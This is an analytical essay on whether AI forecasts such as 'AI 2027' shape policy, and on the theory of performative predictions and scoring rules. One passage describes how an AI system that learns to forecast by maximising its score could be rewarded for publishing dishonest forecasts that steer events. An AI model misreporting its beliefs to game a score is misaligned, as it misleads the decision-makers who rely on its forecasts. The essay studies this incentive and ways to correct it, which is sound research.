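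The commenter's reading has some support. In February 2025, before the scenario appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and his later "I don't know" is milder than that. But Douthat brought up the pause, and Vance answered by talking about the race. Two months later, the White House committed itself to the race in its AI Action Plan. Reading "AI 2027" evidently did not turn the administration towards restraint that summer.

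Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, had foreseen part of this reaction in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He expected that governments would feel intense pressure to step in once AI mastered cyberwarfare. This would weaken the case for a pause, since nobody would want China's automated hackers to get ahead, but it might also mean that some regulation was already in place by the time AI could help make biological weapons.

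According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the administration had "just" come around to the idea of AI safety by July 2026. That was fifteen months after "AI 2027" was published, and companies had released far more capable models in between, so the timing gives little reason to think the scenario caused the change.

"AI 2027" also offered little guidance to officials it persuaded. Its authors preferred slowing down to racing, but they did not endorse many of the choices in either ending. They published their recommendations only in July 2026, in the essay "AI 2040: Plan A". It proposes that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 and several companies in several countries approach it slowly. Companies would open everything to outside scrutiny except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Kokotajlo told Axios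 that such advice is worth giving "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

A speaker on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* accuses the scenario "AI 2027" and Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" of helping to bring about the race they describe. The record in China does not support this so far. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that China does not seem to have merged its AI projects or given priority to acquiring computing power, steps that "AI 2027" had predicted for mid-2026. Nor does this show that the warning worked, because nobody has named anything that China's leaders decided differently after reading the scenario. Coverage in at least one mainstream Chinese outlet included a timeline that omitted everything about China, so its readers would not have learned about the race from it.

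### A small experiment

One researcher tested whether a crisis scenario makes people give up on cooperation. The 42 participants came from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a constant topic. All of them estimated the probability that the United States and China would take each of four cooperative steps within the next 100 years.

About half of the participants, chosen at random, first read a scenario in which they were the US president. China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and China would give it control of the Chinese military within days or weeks. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and these participants had to say whether they would authorise it.

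| Step by the United States and China | Estimate without the scenario | Estimate after the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agree not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Allow mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Mutually and robustly pause AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Move most AI research into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

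All four estimates were higher in the group that read the scenario. If the scenario had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (combined p = 0.040). However, 38% of those who read the scenario, or about eight people, authorised the strike.

With around 21 people in each group, one person answering 100% instead of 0% moves the group's average by nearly five points, about as much as the whole difference on inspections. The four rises are also not independent evidence, because someone who is hopeful about one kind of agreement tends to be hopeful about the others. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the participants were readers of a forum about AI risk and do not represent generals or voters. They also answered straight after reading, so the effect may have faded within a day.

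Another problem is that the experiment measured whether participants expected two countries to cooperate, which differs from a willingness to cooperate. The only decision participants made was whether to attack, and only one of the two groups was asked to make it, so the results don't show whether the scenario made people more warlike. At most, they count against the claim that reading about a US-China crisis must make cooperation seem hopeless, and they justify a larger study.

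### Fatalism and lost trust

Some critics argue that a vivid warning can persuade people that nothing will help. Sun reports that Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang accuse "AI 2027" of obscuring the power people have over the outcome, and of using its authors' credentials to make doom look inevitable. A reader who believes doom is inevitable has no reason to support a treaty, and the forecast could then come true through inaction. Even admirers of the forecast may conclude that nothing will help. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic one and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

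But MIRI also campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so people can think a disaster likely and still work to prevent it. Kokotajlo's remedy is to publish more scenarios, so that readers see many possible futures instead of one. His team held a contest for alternatives and received about 15 entries, most of them poor, so readers still have few detailed scenarios of a future to hope for.

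If a warning seems to have failed, people may also be less likely to trust its authors' next one. The title "AI 2027" made this more likely, because 2027 was only the authors' modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of AGI at publication. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, ranged from 2028 to 2035. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), published by the authors' own organisation, AI Futures Project, reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. His co-author Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Several newspapers compared the old mode with new medians or model outputs, which made the revision look larger than it was. The Guardian said in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity".

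The authors have responded by publicly tracking the scenario's accuracy. By mid-2026, they judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and their expected dates had moved slightly closer again. "AI 2027" gained much of its credibility from a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, which correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

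The authors have also made their forecast dates conditional, so the dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. If governments do hold AI back, a late arrival will not show that the forecasts were wrong. Readers who miss the condition may still count it as an error, and newspapers had already overlooked the difference between a mode and a median.

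## The view that forecasts change little

Daniel Kokotajlo says that AI companies would have found another justification without "AI 2027", and the same may be true of decision-makers in general. If so, published warnings neither speed up nor slow AI development, and decisions are driven by money, rivalry, bureaucratic interest and visible accidents.

There is a good case for this view. Companies build larger AI models because investors expect customers to pay for them. Governments buy military AI because they can see what a rival has already fielded, and that worries them without any forecast. Agencies and armed services want missions and budgets, as the US Air Force and Navy did when they competed over nuclear targets. New safety rules often follow a disaster, once voters have seen the danger for themselves.

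People use forecasts to support decisions they have already made. One sign of this is that the same fear can accompany opposite policies, as fear of China did under Presidents Biden and Trump. Some critics say that AI companies also cite dangers to win rules that suit them.

Sarma and colleagues observed in early 2026 that AI systems had passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that their designers had expected to last for years, yet policy "did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone". Governments that hardly reacted to what AI had already done seem unlikely to react to forecasts. But the observation does not rule out a gradual response to many milestones, and forecasts may also affect policy gradually.

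### Why officials leave forecasts unused

Decision-makers "have historically underused forecasts", according to Sarma and colleagues, partly because a probability alone does not show what any action would achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a war that would cost $100 billion, and that a treaty would cost $5 billion to negotiate. The treaty would be worth signing if it cut the chance to 10%, saving $10 billion on average, but not if it cut the chance only to 18%, saving $2 billion. The 20% forecast is equally correct in both cases, so it is not enough to decide whether to sign.

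Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, like those in the survey of nuclear specialists. The 2026 Delphi study of AI experts does this only in part, because it associates pragmatic measures with lower risk without specifying which measures officials should take.

US intelligence agencies had a long opportunity to use forecasts. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network. People in such a market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents on a contract that pays a dollar implies a 60% chance. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, trading with points instead of money. The agencies' research arm also ran a forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015, with participants from the general public. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave extra weight to its most accurate members. It beat the classified market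 by 25–30%, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022).

Hardly anyone used the results. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 national security professionals who knew the programmes. One interviewee estimated that the prediction market's forecasts had appeared in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports over the market's lifetime. None knew of any attempt to use the forecasting tournament's method in finished reports. Funding for the market ran out in 2020.

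The interviewees' explanations fit the view that institutions matter more than information:

| Obstacle to using the forecasts | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Unclear methods | 8% |

No office had the job of getting the forecasts into reports. Some interviewees thought analysts feared a numerical record of their mistakes, or disliked a system that counted a junior colleague's opinion as much as a senior one's. Another said few high-stakes choices depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Many believed a single powerful "champion" could get the forecasts used, for instance by asking to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing.

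These percentages are rough. Samotin and colleagues found most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and they derived the figures from answers to a question about how to make future programmes last. The agencies may also have had less to gain from the market than its advocates suppose. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputes the study that found the market superior to ordinary reports. Five outside analysts in that study had to turn the reports' wording into probabilities, so some of the errors could be the analysts' own.

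The market's closure was not unusual. Ciocca and colleagues list 14 US government forecasting programmes since 1994, of which 11 had closed by 2021. Many were research projects not meant to be permanent, but the Policy Analysis Market closed in 2003, the year it opened, after an outcry about betting on national security. Ciocca and colleagues consider a British government platform, Cosmic Bazaar, more successful.

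Officials do sometimes use forecasts. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* describes a forecast of how many Ukrainian refugees would reach the country by the end of 2022. Widely quoted estimates were in the tens of thousands, but the forecasters prepared scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000, and the true number was more than 430,000. Several ministries drew on a study that used these scenarios when they designed support for housing, education and employment. A number was enough for the ministries because they were preparing for the refugees, not trying to change how many came. Officials trying to prevent a war, however, need to know what their own actions would change.

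People who have tried to bring forecasts into government draw similar lessons. CNAS, a Washington think tank, studied a State Department bureau that used Good Judgment's tournaments, and advised forecasters to build their predictions into a framework for making decisions (CNAS, 2017). *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, which draws on its author's work with ministers, argues that accuracy is the wrong goal. In the author's experience, numbers help most when two people in a meeting discover their estimates are 40 percentage points apart.

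This evidence does not show that public warnings about AI have no effect. Most of the neglected forecasts were anonymous numbers meant for other officials. Unlike forecasts in a classified market, a published scenario also reaches voters, investors and legislators, who can put pressure on officials.

### An accurate warning about Yugoslavia

One well-documented case of an ignored forecast is a classified US intelligence estimate from October 1990. The agencies predicted that Yugoslavia would "cease to function as a federal state within one year" and probably dissolve within two. They expected the break-up to be violent, and no agency dissented. The estimate leaked to the New York Times within six weeks, so both officials and the public knew of it. The agencies wrongly expected early fighting in Kosovo, but the country fell apart much as predicted. *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and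 Miles, 2015) nevertheless found that the estimate had "no apparent impact on policy".

Senior officials were busy with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the decline of the Soviet Union. European governments said the Balkans were their responsibility. James Dobbins, then at the State Department, recalled that a crisis a year away was something to deal with later. The estimate also offered no options. David Gompert of the National Security Council said it mostly confirmed what he knew, but he needed "some course of action the consequences of which would not be horrible". The United States intervened about five years later, after ethnic cleansing in Bosnia. One analyst close to the drafting concluded that only atrocities catch Washington's attention.

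This strongly supports the view that governments respond to events rather than forecasts. But some officials who did nothing may have believed the forecast. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, later explained the administration's caution by saying that he and two colleagues knew the region well and saw almost no chance of fixing the conflict. If so, they agreed with the estimate but did not act on it because they thought action was useless.

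The forecast may even have discouraged American action. The US ambassador to Yugoslavia feared that it would become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its flat statement that America could do little "might take the heart out of American efforts". Treverton and Miles do not show that this happened, and it would be hard to detect, because people fail to act both when a warning discourages them and when they ignore it.

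### Whether estimates should count, and whether they do

Some sceptics question how much attention forecasts deserve, rather than how much they get. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic. An insurer can justify the probability of a car crash by counting past crashes, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones should occur, but no comparable theory describes how AI and its governance will develop.

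That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

Track records also cannot show whom to trust, because a forecaster could say 1% when the true probability is one in a million and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, except that one of them never states a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Forecasters are scored with formulas that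 compare their stated probabilities with the outcomes. Under one common formula, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the cautious forecaster is worse, and under another it would take about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates. They argue that a liberal democratic state may limit freedom only for reasons that reasonable people cannot simply reject. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

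A reader points out in a comment below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot know that restricting AI would be "likely to increase" it, as they also maintain. They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a reason not to restrict AI but doesn't show that restrictions would increase the risk. Their argument is also weaker against estimates of war than against estimates of extinction, because forecasters can learn from many past wars and international crises, even if few of them involved AI.

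Narayanan and Kapoor would have less reason to worry about unreliable risk estimates if officials ignored them. Yet they also observe that the estimates mostly signal that some experts are alarmed, and that people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, for example, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of AI doom at 15% and called herself a techno-optimist.

A forecast's influence need not depend on its reliability. The Yugoslavia estimate was accurate, but no one has identified anything it changed. Admiral Davidson's warning about Taiwan influenced budgets, although it was one man's judgement and gave no probability. The American response to estimates of the likelihood of Russian nuclear use in 2022 suggests that leaders do sometimes take numerical forecasts into account.

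### Causes and excuses

A forecast can affect a vote even when people cite it only to defend what they already want. Imagine a legislature of 100 members in which 45 support a weapons bill because it would bring jobs to their districts. Six more would vote for it, but only if they could give their voters a respectable reason. A published warning gives them one, and the bill passes 51 to 49, although the warning has changed nobody's opinion of the danger.

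One reply, following Kokotajlo's argument, is that the six would have found another reason without the warning. Sometimes they would, so a warning's effect depends on how good the other available reasons are. A warning that gives a date, from an admiral responsible for the Pacific, is harder to replace than another essay about competition with China. A justification can also shape a decision that officials would have made anyway. Officials who justify new weapons by the danger of war in 2027 have a reason to prefer weapons that factories can deliver by then.

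Officials may cite a forecast to justify a decision they had already made, so a first step is to check what they had decided before the forecast appeared. Davidson's testimony, for example, came too late to explain why the Pacific Deterrence Initiative was created, though it could explain why Congress later funded the programme so generously. Timing alone is weak evidence, because forecasters and officials read the same news and may reach the same conclusion independently. The evidence is stronger if a decision copies a date, number or remedy from the forecast, as when the American chip industry built its roadmaps around Moore's Law.

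Private documents are even better evidence of whether a forecast influenced a decision. If officials discussed the forecast while they were choosing between options, it may have affected their choice, but if it first appears in the press release, it was probably used to justify a decision they had already made. Private documents can also reveal hidden influence, since an official may act on a forecast without mentioning it in public.

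Treverton and Miles could compare declassified estimates, oral histories and their own interviews. One senior official told them that Washington was tired after the war over Kuwait and that "the Europeans gave us a good excuse not to get involved". Other recollections were less reliable. Several officials said years later that the Yugoslavia estimate had contained nothing new, but Treverton and Miles think this was true only from late 1991, after events had confirmed the estimate. For recent AI decisions, the equivalent evidence would be drafts of documents such as Pete Hegseth's order on military AI or the White House's AI Action Plan, and the memos officials exchanged while writing them.

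## Whether a forecast that people act on can be correct or tested

If governments and companies act on a forecast of war, they may change how likely war is, so an estimate that was right when the analyst made it may be wrong once people have read it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Later work has found that correct forecasts often exist, but they can be harmful and very hard to check.

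### Reaction functions

The reaction function r(p) gives the true probability of an event after a forecaster publishes the probability p. A public forecast is correct if r(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of r. The examples below use invented numbers for the chance of a war between two countries that compete over AI.

Suppose alarming forecasts make both countries arm, so that publishing a forecast p makes the chance of war r(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p. If an analyst publishes a forecast of 5%, the chance of war becomes 7.5%. If the analyst publishes 7.5% instead, the chance becomes 8.75%. The only correct public forecast is 10%, because 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Publishing the correct forecast is more harmful than publishing the incorrect 5%, because it makes the chance of war 10% instead of 7.5%.

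Now suppose the two governments open arms talks only if the published chance of war is at least 15%, and that talks lower the chance from 20% to 5%. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 15% leaves the chance at 20% and any forecast of 15% or more lowers it to 5%. An analyst who honestly publishes 20% prompts the talks that remove most of the risk, which makes the forecast look too high.

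Suppose instead that the governments mobilise their forces when the published chance of war is at least 10%, and that mobilising raises the chance from 5% to 30%. A forecast of 5% would then be correct because the governments would not mobilise, and a forecast of 30% would also be correct because they would. The analyst can't choose between the two on accuracy, but war is six times as likely if the analyst publishes 30%.

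The arming and mobilisation examples fit the view that warnings feed a race, and the arms-talks example fits the view that they restrain it. If forecasts have little effect on events, r(p) is almost the same for every p, and an analyst can publish an ordinary estimate without accounting for the effect of publishing it.

There can be more than two correct forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that predicts whether its readers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. The 60% forecast is unstable, because a slightly lower or higher forecast moves the actual chance even further from 60% in the same direction.

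Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, holds that a forecaster should not choose among several correct forecasts, especially if the forecaster is an AI system that people consult for predictions. Heitzig proposes that the forecaster instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule set in advance. The true probability must fall inside the reported set however readers narrow it down and act on the result.

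In the mobilisation example, suppose the chance of war is 5% if the analyst says nothing, and either 5% or 30% if the analyst publishes a set of probabilities, depending on how the governments interpret it. Heitzig's basic rule then gives only 5%, because it builds its answer from what happens when the analyst says nothing. A more even-handed version includes every single-number forecast that would be correct if published, so it gives both 5% and 30%, or the whole range between them. This leaves the governments, rather than the analyst, to select the outcome. If they plan for the worst number in the range, they mobilise and the chance becomes 30%.

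### The proofs of 1954 and their critics

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions. Simon wrote about election polls, which can change how people vote. Grunberg and Modigliani considered the price of a commodity, which depends on what suppliers expect and therefore on what forecasters tell them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their model as p = R(P), where P is the published price forecast and p is the resulting price.

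Both proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability the argument is simple. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal. Because a probability cannot be below 0 or above 1, the reaction curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. In the arms-talks example, the curve drops suddenly from 20% to 5%, jumping from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

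The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to assume continuous quantities. Voters, for instance, make separate choices, and a result changes by whole votes. Barrow (1998) repeated the objection in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, insisting that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Barrow was replying to a reviewer, Steven Durlauf, who thought the objection missed the point about self-consistent prediction.

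The objection is sound if the forecaster knows exactly how everyone will react. A less certain forecaster can often find a correct forecast, even when the choice is all or nothing. Suppose the analyst in the arms-talks example knows only that the governments' threshold lies between 10% and 20%, with every value equally likely. A forecast of 14% then has a 40% chance of bringing about talks. The overall chance of war is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%, which matches the forecast. This match depends on the analyst not knowing the threshold, since an insider who knew it would put the chance of war at either 5% or 20%.

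Aubert also considered the proof redundant, because experience had already shown that a published election forecast can come true. That is a fair objection for elections, but there is no comparable record for wars over AI, so a theoretical argument is more useful there.

The 14% example also shows why trial and error may fail to find a correct forecast. If the analyst publishes 13%, the chance of war becomes 15.5%. Correcting the forecast to 15.5% lowers the chance to 11.75%, and correcting it again raises the chance to about 17.4%. After two more corrections, the forecasts alternate between 20% and 5% forever. Roger Buck, who devised the wheat example, argued that a correct public forecast is possible provided such a series of corrections settles. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this "an admittedly tempting mistake" about their theorem. An analyst who knows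 the reaction function can calculate 14% before publishing anything, even if the corrections would never settle.

The reaction function is hard to know. Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster may never find a correct forecast, even if one exists, because finding it requires knowing, among other things, how far people will believe it. If the governments in the arming example reacted half as strongly to forecasts, r(p) would be 0.05 + 0.25p and the correct forecast would fall from 10% to about 6.7%. Studies of AI and war publish probabilities but do not estimate how strongly governments would react to other probabilities. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, adds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

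Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even where a correct private one does not. The main obstacle to a correct public forecast is then whether people believe the forecaster.

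A government that races only if it expects its rival to race is a tracker, but this result may not apply to AI, because the model assumes a very large number of people, none of whom can noticeably affect the total. With two governments and a few companies, any one of them could upset the forecast alone. If the result did apply, a sufficiently trusted forecaster could predict either a race or restraint and be right.

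### Calibrated forecasts that are no use

Forecasters often aim for calibration, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, no matter how the outcome depends on the forecast, even if that dependence has sudden jumps. The method is based on procedures that work even against an opponent who chooses the outcome after seeing the forecast. The forecaster makes many predictions, observes the results, then picks at random from the prediction rules used so far.

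The randomness is necessary when no single number is correct. In the arms-talks example with a threshold of exactly 15%, the analyst could publish 14.9% two times out of three and 15% the rest of the time. War has a 20% chance after a forecast of 14.9% and a 5% chance after a forecast of 15%, so it has a 15% chance on average, almost exactly the average forecast. But each forecast is wrong every time the analyst publishes it. The forecasts pass only tests that treat 14.9% and 15% as practically the same, although the governments in the example treat them very differently.

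Perdomo's method also requires publishing forecasts repeatedly, because the forecaster learns how people react by seeing what happens after each one. A school district can do this when it predicts which pupils will graduate, but nobody can run a crisis between nuclear powers thousands of times.

Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can be a bad one. In his example, the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or less, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a number just above it is calibrated, but tells people no more than a coin toss would. The average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% would make the event very unlikely and a forecast of 100% would make it almost certain, so either would have an error of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor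 must steer events as well as match them. If the event is a war, it matters a great deal which of these two forecasts is made, even though they have the same error.

### What a scoring rule rewards

Tournaments and companies often reward forecasters using a scoring rule, a formula that calculates a score from the stated probability and the outcome. A common one is the squared error, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. When forecasts cannot influence the event, this rule is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the exact probability they believe.

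The guarantee fails when people react to the forecast. Suppose r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, so that the only honest forecast is 50%. The event happens with probability r(p), giving an error of (1 − p)², and otherwise the error is p². The expected squared error is therefore

r(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − r(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

This is highest at exactly 50%, so the honest forecaster gets the worst expected score.

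| Published forecast | True probability after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.2000 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2500 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.2000 |

The expected error is the sum of (p − r(p))², the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, and r(p)(1 − r(p)), which measures how unpredictable the event is. At a forecast of 50% the gap is zero, but the event is as unpredictable as it can be. A forecast of 0% or 100% is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it makes the event easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than the gap adds.

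Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, call a prediction stable if no other prediction would have a lower error in the world it creates. The honest 50% is stable in this sense. A prediction is optimal if it has the lowest error when each prediction is scored in the world that it creates itself. In the table, 0% and 100% are both optimal, although war is four times as likely after one as after the other.

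Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions with a single honest forecast that does not earn the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except when it rules out some outcome altogether. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reaction functions, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

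War is usually unlikely, so examples with low probabilities are more relevant. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a probability that drifts part of the way towards the published forecast. If the original chance of war is 10% and it drifts a tenth of the way, the honest forecast is 10%, but 5% has the best expected score, though its expected error is only slightly lower (0.088 instead of 0.090). If warnings instead lower the risk, the forecaster scores better by exaggerating it. For example, if publishing a forecast p makes the chance of war 0.2 − 0.5p, the honest forecast is about 13%, but 22.5% scores best and lowers the true chance to 8.75%.

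In both examples, the scoring rule rewards the forecaster for making an unlikely war less likely, because a rarer event is easier to predict. When war is more likely than not, the rule instead rewards making it more certain. Either effect is probably small for a think tank, which may care more about its reputation and funding than about a score that nobody can calculate for decades. The incentive matters more if an AI system learns to forecast by maximising its score, the case that concerns Oesterheld and colleagues.

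Scoring rules offer a partial remedy. For an event with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. But the rewards would have to vary absurdly, with perhaps millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, such as peace, conventional war and nuclear war, no scoring rule can do this.

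Another approach is to repeat the forecast many times, with the forecaster each time treating people's last reaction as fixed. Under suitable conditions the forecasts settle on an honest answer, though this again needs many similar events. Chan suggests paying forecasters a fixed fee and penalising them if an audit finds they misreported. Investigators could, for example, demand internal documents showing what a forecaster privately believed. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, which would make misreporting hard to detect.

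### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts help officials choose what to do, and they can also stay correct when people act on them. In the arms-talks example, no single number is correct, but "20% without talks, 5% with them" is correct even if the governments read the forecast and open talks because of it.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example about Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing if a forecaster predicts that many infections are more likely than not. Distancing prevents the infections, and without it they occur, so any single forecast turns out wrong. A forecast can be right if it gives one answer with distancing and another without it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes forecasts of this kind, projecting temperatures under several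 air pollution scenarios.

The remedy requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the named action, and that nothing else influence both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee a correct conditional forecast when one knows only which things affect which, and not how strongly. Temperature projections come close to meeting them because the climate responds to emissions, not to reports about them.

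Publishing a forecast of war may well make it wrong. Suppose American analysts publish a forecast that puts the risk of war at 20% if Washington shows no restraint and 5% if it does. China's leaders can read the forecast and may put their forces on alert before Washington decides. If the alert adds four percentage points to the risk in either case, the true figures become 24% and 9%. The analysts could add the alert as another condition and publish four figures instead of two, but allied governments, investors and armed forces might also react, and each reaction would need its own condition.

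Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the same difficulty in bank lending. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank could account for this by predicting the risk at each interest rate. But customers may also learn how the bank judges them and change their payment patterns to look safer, and predicting the risk at each interest rate doesn't account for that.

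The other half of the condition is also doubtful for war. Governments probably find restraint easier when relations with a rival are already good, and good relations make war less likely with or without restraint. A forecaster who compares past cases may therefore credit restraint for peace that good relations caused. Publishing the forecast may also change what restraint means, since a rival that has read it could interpret restraint as fear.

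Even a correct conditional forecast can be tested only for the choice that is made. If Washington chooses restraint, events provide some evidence about the 5% risk forecast with restraint, but none about the 20% forecast without it. A forecaster who wants restraint can therefore publish 60% instead of 20%, and if Washington does choose restraint, the outcome will never reveal the exaggeration.

Ordinary scoring rules may encourage this kind of dishonesty even if the condition holds. Suppose restraint would cut the chance of war from 95% to 60%. An honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.24 with restraint and 0.0475 without it, because an outcome with a 95% chance is easier to predict than one with a 60% chance. The forecaster can therefore score better by claiming that restraint would achieve nothing, so that the government does not try it. Boeken and colleagues show that in some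 settings this incentive can be removed by tying the forecaster's payment partly to how well the decision-maker fares. A forecaster paid this way would be paid less for talking a government out of a useful treaty.

### How an effect could be detected

A war, or the absence of one, is weak evidence about whether a forecast changed anything. A single outcome is compatible with almost any probability, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the forecast had gone unpublished. Effects on AI development are easier to study because budgets, release decisions and rules are far more common than wars.

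One way to test whether a forecast changed what people did is to compare dated documents from before and after its release. The comparison is stronger if it includes something the forecast should not have affected. For example, if a forecast about AI in nuclear command had an effect, spending in that area should change more than spending on AI for logistics.

Documents of this kind cannot rule out other causes that arise at the same time. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, notes that political operatives, donors and the media respond to polls, internal party data, news stories, debates and market prices all at once. It also describes how, in April 2024, a high inflation figure lowered the market's implied chance of a June interest-rate cut from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. An investor who changed plans that week might have been reacting to the market's forecast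 or to the inflation figure itself. Many documents relevant to forecasts of war will also stay secret for decades.

Randomised briefings are much better at separating a forecast's effect from coincidence. An investigator could adapt the experiment on LessWrong readers by giving a random half of a group of officials a briefing with a new forecast and the other half a briefing of equal length without it. Everyone would then divide a budget or choose between a pause and faster development. Asking them again a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

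Besco (2016) used a comparable design with voters, in a survey experiment on a national sample of Americans. Partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often talked about their vote with others. This supports the idea that published numbers can change political choices, though voters who follow a poll have little in common with officials who read a warning about war. The effect of conversation also suggests that a similar experiment with officials would be difficult, since they may discuss the forecast with colleagues in the comparison group.

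A briefing experiment would also need nearly 400 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a pause from 50% to 60%. That is far more than take part in most major decisions about AI, and those who do may refuse to join the experiment or may have already read the forecast. The experiment could show that a forecast changes what officials say they would do, but not that it changes what a government does. It would also miss much of the effect of publication, because it leaves out the investors, voters and rival governments who would see a public forecast.

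Before a prominent scenario is published, supporters of each view could also record what effects they expect it to have. Those who think warnings speed up AI development might predict a sharp rise in military spending on AI, and those who think warnings restrain it might predict new talks or a delayed release. Those who think forecasts change little would predict that existing trends continue. Each group would have to give probabilities and dates, so that a vague prediction could not count as a success.

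Written records matter because memory is unreliable. Earlier work had found that an event seems more probable once people hear that it has happened, and the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth went on to study how people remember their own predictions. Without a record, a supporter of any of the three views could sincerely remember expecting whatever happened. The predictions should also stay sealed until the date they concern, because officials could react to them too.

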